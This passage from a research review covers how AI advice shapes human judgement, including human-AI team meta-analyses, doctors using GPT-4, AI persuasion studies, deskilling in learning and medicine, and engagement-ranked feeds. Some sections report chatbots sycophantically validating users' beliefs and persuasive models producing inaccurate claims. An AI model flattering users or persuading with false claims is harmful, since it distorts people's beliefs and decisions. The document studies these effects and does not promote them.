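Formal models show that a spiral is possible in principle. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, a perfectly rational person becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis if she mistakes a sycophantic source for an unbiased one. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a model by Chandra and colleagues in which even ideal Bayesian reasoners can develop delusions. But the people in Batista and Griffiths's experiment who became too sure of a rule about even numbers were not deluded. They lost confidence as soon as they saw numbers that did not fit, whereas clinical delusions persist despite strong contrary evidence.

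The term "sycophancy" can also obscure important differences between behaviours. *Characterizing the spiral* points out that in discussions of delusions it can mean validating a belief, elaborating on it, being effusive or mirroring the user's emotions. A chatbot that calls a suspicion understandable may have a different effect from one that names supposed conspirators.

The cases and models can't be used to estimate how common such delusions are. The 0.076% in Sharma and colleagues' study is the share of conversations with severe potential for reality distortion, which includes fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. This figure doesn't measure how many people become deluded, because one person can have many such conversations and someone who reads a false claim may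 not believe it. To find out how often chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare their rate of new delusions with that of similar people who don't use chatbots.

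## When AI advice makes people judge better

Most of the experiments described so far used advice that was wrong, biased or one-sided, because the researchers wanted to know whether people would follow it. When researchers test ordinary systems without planting errors, people usually do better with AI than without it. But on average, the person and the AI together do worse than whichever of them does better alone.

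### Averages across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than today's assistants. The meta-analysis compares groups using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation.

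People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

The shortfall came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, where it averaged 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either the person or the AI alone, by an average of 0.19. That average came from only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero, though it was significantly higher than the average for decisions. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a bigger difference. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

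In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the results, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By October 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but underperformed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

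The shortfall is the less certain figure, because only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone. Excluding eight outliers reduces it to 0.20. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

One result from 2024 does not seem to hold for generative AI. In the newer experiments, people with AI far outperformed people alone when the AI was stronger than the person, but not when the person was stronger. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to publish, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind today's. Better models would not necessarily close the gap between people with AI and AI alone, because they raise both scores.

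Comparison with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because researchers can score both to find out which was better, while someone deciding whether to trust an assistant often doesn't know which is better.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Two trials gave doctors access to GPT-4 without tampering with its answers. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

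The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the results are consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, based on only three attempts at the cases. The estimated gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors without it was 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

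The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, including which tests to order and treatments to offer. Such questions often have no single right answer, because the best plan depends on the patient's preferences and circumstances. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those with only conventional resources. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

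The doctors with GPT-4 also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for time reduced the benefit to 5.4 points, and adjusting for the length of the answers reduced it to 3.7. The length adjustment may remove some real benefit, because a doctor who learns of another useful test will write more. But the scoring did not penalise wrong suggestions, so doctors may have scored higher just by listing more suggestions. A separate check found severe potential harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it.

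### How a good adviser can fail to help

In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it. Doctors who used GPT-4 gained about 2 of those points, or an eighth of the gap. In the management trial, the gap was 7.3 points, and doctors with GPT-4 gained 6.5, almost all of it. Three transcripts from the diagnosis trial were lost, but the other 22 show that every doctor used GPT-4.

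Access to a good AI adviser improves a decision only if three steps all succeed. A doctor, for example, has to ask a question that gets a good answer, recognise that the answer is better than her own, and use it. If each step succeeds half the time, she gets only an eighth of the possible benefit, even with an excellent adviser.

The trial gives some reason to suspect the first step. The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds before testing it alone, whereas the doctors wrote their own, and only eight of the 50 used language models at least weekly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that doctors may also have anchored on their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but it notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

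Doctors may have gained more in the management trial because they could add GPT-4's suggestions to their plans without giving up their own ideas, whereas accepting a different diagnosis means admitting that their first one was probably wrong. But the two trials also differed in their cases, participants and scoring, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

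An assistant can also help by correcting a belief someone already holds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory with evidence aimed at their reasons or, for a control group, discussed an unrelated topic.

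The dialogues reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average. A 20% reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on the scale, so she would be less sure of the theory but still think it more likely true than false. The effect was still present two months later, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the estimate at about 20%.

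The change of mind was also an improvement in judgement because the AI's evidence was accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

People might have changed their minds because they respected the evidence, trusted the machine or enjoyed being listened to. To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the procedure with 2,193 people and changed one feature at a time. Belief still fell when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. A single message tailored to the person's reasons also reduced belief.

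Telling the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. The AI still said the theory was false, so people who merely deferred to its verdict should have changed their minds as much as before. This is good evidence that most of the effect came from the content of the arguments.

The experiment is less informative about the features that seemed not to matter. In the first of its two studies, most of the altered versions had between 127 and 164 participants. The researchers had planned for groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, but they could easily have missed a loss of a fifth or a quarter. An impression of neutrality or a friendly exchange may therefore help a little, even though neither is necessary.

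### Political persuasion

Evidence also changes political opinions, but the AI's claims about politics have been less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, using a randomly chosen strategy.

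Models shifted opinions most when told to focus on facts and evidence, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than this basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

The instruction to use facts also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The average in the experiments was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about one to between six and seven.

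The false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When told to invent information, one model made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce many facts soon runs out of reliable ones and starts producing false ones.

The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a general 200-word political message by the same model. A single message was enough to reduce conspiracy beliefs, but that message answered reasons the person had just given. The model had much less to respond to when it wrote the political message.

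### AI against expert persuaders

Human persuaders also use facts, but AI might use them more effectively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans ranged from randomly chosen online workers to professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

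The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than the online workers did, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It was then no more persuasive than the debaters, who had by then been coached on how to beat it.

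Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This supports the idea that making more claims increases persuasion, but does not prove it. There were only 13 averages to compare, and the limit on the AI changed its speed and message length as well as the number of claims.

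People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). They were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

A long list of supporting claims is good evidence only if it would be harder to produce for a false position than for a true one. A human expert arguing for a false position may soon run out of things to say, but a language model can produce a long list for almost any position, so the list's length is weak evidence that the position is true. AI can also use the method that was used to talk people out of conspiracy theories to talk them into one, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which it did.

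Most of the political effect had faded when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations build up.

### Better forecasts without better thinking

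Unlike most political opinions, forecasts can be checked against what happens. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people's forecasts became more accurate on average after they saw the AI's recommendations, but this doesn't show that the advice made them think better. Moving partway towards an independent, equally good forecast reduces error on average, because the two forecasts' errors partly cancel, and people can do that without reading the AI's reasoning.

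People who score higher with an AI than either they or the AI score alone must be doing more than copying it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an example from stock control, where people have to order goods before they know how much customers will want. One group worked with the output of a standard mathematical method. For another, a language model used that output to make its own recommendation to the person. People with the language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 for the better of the person without it and the model without a person.

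Anyone who accepted all the model's orders would have got the model's score, so at least some people improved on its recommendations. The result was statistically strong, but it comes from only three scenarios. The test accounted for differences between participants but not for the chance that these scenarios happened to suit people and AI working together. The result also doesn't show whether people improved the orders by reasoning about demand or by overruling the model when its recommendation looked odd.

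### What separates gains from losses

The AI's accuracy on the task matters most when the aim is for people to do better with AI than they would alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people who were worse than the AI at the task improved when they used it, with an effect size of 0.74. As in the worked model of reliance, such people can benefit even if they use the AI carelessly.

A person with AI advice can outperform the AI only if she is right in some of the cases where it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 97% of cases, so a perfect choice between their answers would beat either alone. If the person is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, at least one is right in only 90% of cases, and her answers can't improve on the AI's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a mathematical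 proof that when the correlation between their errors is above a critical level, no way of combining the answers can beat the better of the two.

The trials with doctors probably understate what people can add. Clinicians had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, so GPT-4 had the same information as the doctors who used it. In a clinic, a doctor can notice that a patient looks frightened or is leaving something out. A similar advantage may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

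Advice is also more useful when people can check it. A homeowner who gets a cost estimate for a new roof can ask whether it includes scaffolding, or call a roofer, but someone who gets 37 political claims in 15 minutes can't look them all up. Explanations might make checking easier, but they can also make a mistake more convincing, and the evidence on them is inconsistent. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, while in the newer one people gained more from AI that explained its answers.

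Finally, people need to know when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the type of interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks. The table shows two of those tasks alongside the trials with doctors.

| Task | Person without AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
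| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing patients | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Managing patients' care | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% |

In the bird task, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, so they must often have accepted its answer when their own would have been wrong and kept their own answer when it was right. In the review task, they would have scored 73% by always agreeing with the AI, and overruling it lowered their score by four points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, the people who most need an AI's help are the least able to spot its mistakes. They might do best to accept all its answers, but only if they have good evidence that it is more accurate than they are on that kind of question.

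## What happens to memory and skill, with earlier tools and with AI

People need some knowledge of a subject to spot an AI assistant's mistakes, so it matters whether using the assistant increases or decreases that knowledge. Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a notebook, a map or an AI, to reduce mental work. One example is saving passwords on a computer instead of memorising them (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026, *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*).

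Offloading a task to a tool saves effort but reduces practice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the person will need the skill without the tool, and how serious a failure would be then. A homeowner who lets an assistant estimate the price of a roof loses practice at something she may do only twice in her life. An apprentice roofer who does the same may never learn to price a job, or to notice when the assistant gets a price wrong.

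An experienced roofer who stopped pricing jobs might lose a skill he already had, which researchers call deskilling. Most studies of AI test students or people new to a task, so the results show how much people learn and little about deskilling.

### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

In 1986, Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in school mathematics and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the American fourth grade, at age nine or ten, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that pupils did better when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When they could use calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, though calculator use did not hinder their skills.

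These findings mostly concern pupils whose teachers still taught them arithmetic, so they don't show what happens to people who never learn it. Most adults no longer need long division, but they still need a rough idea of what the answer should be, so that they notice when typing an extra zero has made it ten times too big.

Search engines took over some of the work of remembering facts. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported four experiments on what became known as the Google effect. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who expected it to save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them. In another, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

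Attempts to replicate the 2011 findings have had mixed results. In one of the original experiments, hard questions made people slower to name the colour of computer-related words, as if they had started thinking about computers. A project that repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) failed to reproduce this result. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered information less well after saving it when they had reason to think the saving was reliable.

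Guingrich and colleagues write that people's ability to recall information can deteriorate if they rely on search engines too much. The 2011 experiments support a weaker claim, that people did not store particular facts they expected to find again. This hardly matters for a date or a phone number, but it matters more for facts that help people judge other claims, because people rarely look up a fact to check an answer that seems fine.

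Satellite navigation finds routes that people once had to work out themselves. In a study by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008), people who walked through a town using a GPS device drew less accurate sketch maps than people who had first been shown the route. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found worse spatial memory in those who had used GPS more. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined more in the heavier GPS users.

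Thirteen people are too few to show conclusively that GPS use weakens spatial memory, and nobody assigned them to use GPS. People whose spatial memory is already failing may use GPS more, although the heavy users in the study did not report a poorer sense of direction to begin with. Drivers can usually manage without navigation skills, but they need them when the signal fails or the device sends them the wrong way.

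### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence on whether AI makes people learn less, because researchers choose at random who gets it. In one of the largest, the trial in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues mentioned earlier, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse on a later exam than those who had practised without it. Knowledge at Wharton describes another group in the trial, who used a tutoring version of the chatbot that gave hints rather than answers.

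According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the AI tutor solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI but scored about the same on the later test. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning, even when the AI did not lower test scores.

Lost practice may not be the only reason students with the plain chatbot did worse. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most of them just asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Some may have done badly because they copied faulty methods. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would reduce this harm but make copying more tempting.

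Smaller experiments have tested other tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed it without warning for the last three. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library they had never used, and then take a quiz on it. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, had undergraduates study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which a randomly chosen half of the students got AI help earlier than the rest.

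Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI. The table shows the students' scores on the tests they took without AI.

| Experiment | People tested | Time until the test | Had used AI | Had not used AI |
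|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (second experiment) | 585 | Minutes | 71% | 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Minutes | About 50% | About 65% |
| Barcaui | 120 | 45 days | 57.5% | 68.5% |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | 152 | Next midterm | 70.0 points | 71.5 points* |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Minutes | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Most of the same students | One week | 53.9% | 50.0%* |

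*Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. "Had used AI" includes everyone who had access.

Barcaui's scores come from ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*. Shen and Tamkin describe their gap as 17%, but it was 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15%.

Some of these figures are not robust. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people using a pretest without AI instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

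Contractor and Reyes may also have overestimated the immediate gain, because students with AI more often admitted to breaking the rules of the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the estimated gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. No student broke the rules on the test a week later, when the estimated gain was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.068). Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many studies in this field test specially designed tutoring systems, so the average may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

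People's goals may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on their performance. Students with and without AI both spent about 33 minutes on the task, but those with AI shifted some of their time from writing to reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. Liu and colleagues also paid participants the same amount however many problems they solved. AI could therefore help people learn when that is their goal, but harm their learning when they are just trying to finish the task.

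Differences in how people used the AI support the same conclusion. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI, while the four who had the AI write all their code averaged 39%. In Contractor and Reyes' study, the students who had the AI do the work, only about seven of them, submitted the best essays but had lost that advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

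Comparisons like these mix up the effect of a habit with the kind of person who has it, and Liu and colleagues' results show how misleading that can be. Participants who asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, while the control group solved 77% after much the same practice. Those who reported not using the AI were probably better at fractions or more motivated.

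Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, steering learners towards explanations, hints or their own notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out in its summary that the largest gap in the programmers' quiz results was on debugging. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The gap matters beyond the quiz because programmers need the same skill to find mistakes in code that an AI has written. The AI group was not significantly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the others.

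### Studies over months and years

Longer studies give weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, because students decide for themselves whether to use AI, but they can show effects that take years to appear. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving points on the screen.

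In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In a separate set of placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when nobody was supervising them, a pattern that is hard to explain without AI.

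The evidence on learning is weaker. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who once had a 60% chance, that means a drop to about 53%, with a confidence interval from about 46% to just under 60%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The researchers treat this as evidence against explanations other than AI, but the same pattern could appear if students' reading had worsened for some other reason, lowering their supervised scores on word problems, while AI raised their unsupervised ones. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which runs ALEKS.

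In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. They compared how each student's results changed after the student started using AI with how other students' results changed over the same period. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% on the high school entrance exam and by 24% on the college entrance exam, and the full loss took about two years to emerge.

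The losses extended beyond mathematics. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* gives average falls of 27% in social sciences, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Younger students lost more than older ones.

This method removes fixed differences between students, such as ability, but it assumes that users' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way as non-users'. Losing interest in school, for example, may lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse. According to Contractor and Reyes' summary, the losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who spent as long on it as other students had the same scores. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces study time, though the slower users may also have been more conscientious.

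### Experienced workers

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 1,443 patients at four Polish centres. All had colonoscopies without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths or in the three months after.

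Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the tool arrived and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* puts the 95% confidence interval for this fall at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The lost skill still matters because a missed adenoma can turn into cancer.

The study had no comparison group that never got the tool, so it is weaker evidence on cause than the experiments or the longer school studies. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns that other factors might have influenced the results. For example, the doctors may have been busier, or the centres may have started to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Even if the tool was the cause, the doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for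 its prompts rather than lost the ability to see a growth, and they would recover from a habit faster than from a lost skill.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes their findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy as a reassuring signal. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps the senior lawyers already knew enough to see why the AI's draft was better than their own.

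### Brain activity and self-reports

In a widely noticed study at the MIT Media Lab, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). According to *PAUSE* (2026), those with ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt".

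The claim of lasting harm is based on a final session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written without it used it. Only 18 people took part, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the research but argue that some results could be interpreted more conservatively.

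People who do less of a task would be expected to show less brain activity during it, so lower activity alone does not show that their abilities have weakened. They may also forget an essay because they wrote little of it, not because their memory has got worse. So although the study was an experiment, it is weak evidence about lasting skill, which test scores measure more directly than EEG readings do.

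Surveys provide the weakest evidence on cause. In 2025, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own abilities reported more. The survey did not test anyone's thinking, and people often use a tool to spend less effort on a task. People also judge their own learning badly. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students with AI rated their knowledge no higher than students without it did, although they scored better on the test.

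### From single operations to whole beliefs

Assistants can take over much more of a person's thinking than the earlier tools did.

| Tool | What it takes over | How the user can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic on numbers the user enters | By rough estimate |
| Search engine | Finding and storing facts | By comparing pages |
| Satellite navigation | Choosing a route to a place the user names | By road signs, and by arriving |
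| Assistant | Any step, including what to ask and which evidence counts | Depends on the question, and sometimes not at all |

A calculator user still has to decide which numbers to multiply and what to do with the result. An AI assistant can tell a homeowner to ask about repairs instead of a new roof, list the considerations, weigh them and recommend a decision. She gets no practice at these steps if she accepts the assistant's answer to each one.

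Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written with an AI that suggested text, and analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began judging the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then developed the suggested ones. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

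Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for relying on an outside source to form, keep or revise a belief. By their definition, a person offloads a belief to an AI if she adopts it at least partly because of what the AI wrote, reasons or acts on it, and still holds it in later situations. They contrast this with delegation, in which the AI does the research but the person decides what to believe. A homeowner who asks an AI for the signs of a failing roof and then inspects her own is delegating. She offloads the belief if she decides the roof is failing because the AI told her so, collects repair quotes, and still believes it months later.

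The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens. Its conditions also seem to cover much ordinary trust in other people. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a person giving testimony passes on a belief, whereas an AI generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have reached alone. But a good teacher or a persuasive friend does that too. They draw a stronger contrast with books and search engines, which do not hold a conversation or adapt each answer to the individual.

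### Offloading as ordinary thinking

The philosopher Andy Clark argues that some thinking takes place outside the head. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, much as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what he has written in it.

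Clark applied this view to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools. One of his examples is the board game Go, where human players' moves became more original after superhuman programs appeared. If he is right, testing people without their AI is a little like testing Otto without his notebook, because it measures only part of the thinking system.

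The comparison with Otto has limits because he wrote the notebook entries himself after accepting them as true, and they stay the same until he changes them. An assistant writes new text each time, and its maker can change how it answers. Otto can safely trust his notebook automatically because it contains only what he already believed, but someone who trusts an assistant the same way accepts claims they have never examined.

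Both views predict that people will do worse when researchers take the tool away, so the usual experiment cannot distinguish between them. A better test would be to randomly assign trainees to work with or without an assistant for a year, then give everyone an assistant that makes occasional mistakes. Trainees who had used an assistant all year should catch fewer mistakes than the others if it had replaced their judgement. If it had instead become a well-integrated part of their thinking, they should catch at least as many, because they would know its weaknesses.

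Researchers could also test whether people use the effort they save for harder thinking. If they do, long-term users should improve at some part of the work that the assistant does not do, as pupils with calculators might improve at setting up problems. To test whether a belief has become a person's own, researchers could show her good evidence against it while the assistant is unavailable. She might weigh the evidence and change her mind, or she might be unable to say why she held the belief and wait to ask the assistant again.

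## What feeds ranked by engagement do to attention and opinion

A social media feed shows people posts they did not ask for, whereas they open a calculator, a map or an assistant when they have a question. Early feeds were chronological, with the newest posts from followed accounts at the top. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching.

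Critics suspect that ranking by engagement exploits a bias in attention. People tend to notice posts that are moral, emotional or about their own group, whether or not they are glad to have seen them. There is fairly strong evidence that engagement-based ranking favours such posts, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seeing more of them changes people's opinions.

### How the ranking works

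The program predicts how likely a user is to take each possible action on a post, multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a reply × weight of a reply) + …

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

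Suppose the homeowner's feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and either of two posts could be ranked first.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's comparison of local roofers, which she values | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| A stranger's insult to people who vote as she does, which angers her | 3% | 8% | 0.03 + 0.80 = 0.83 |

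The insult scores four times as high as the neighbour's post, although she is three times as likely to like the neighbour's. If likes and replies had equal weight, the posts would tie at 0.11, so any extra weight on replies puts the insult first. A company might give replies more weight because a reply takes more effort than a like and so seems to show more interest, but the formula doesn't measure whether she wanted to see the post.

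Her reaction then becomes training data. If she replies to the insult, the company has another example of her replying to that kind of post, which it uses to improve its predictions.

This loop does not necessarily make her feed steadily angrier. If the program already predicts correctly that she replies to 8% of insults, showing her more of them will only confirm the estimate. The feed can get angrier if she gets into the habit of arguing or follows the accounts she argues with, or if authors notice which posts get replies and write more posts like those. It can also get angrier if the program shows her so few posts from neighbours that it never gets enough data to estimate how much she likes them.

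### What people click on and what they say they want

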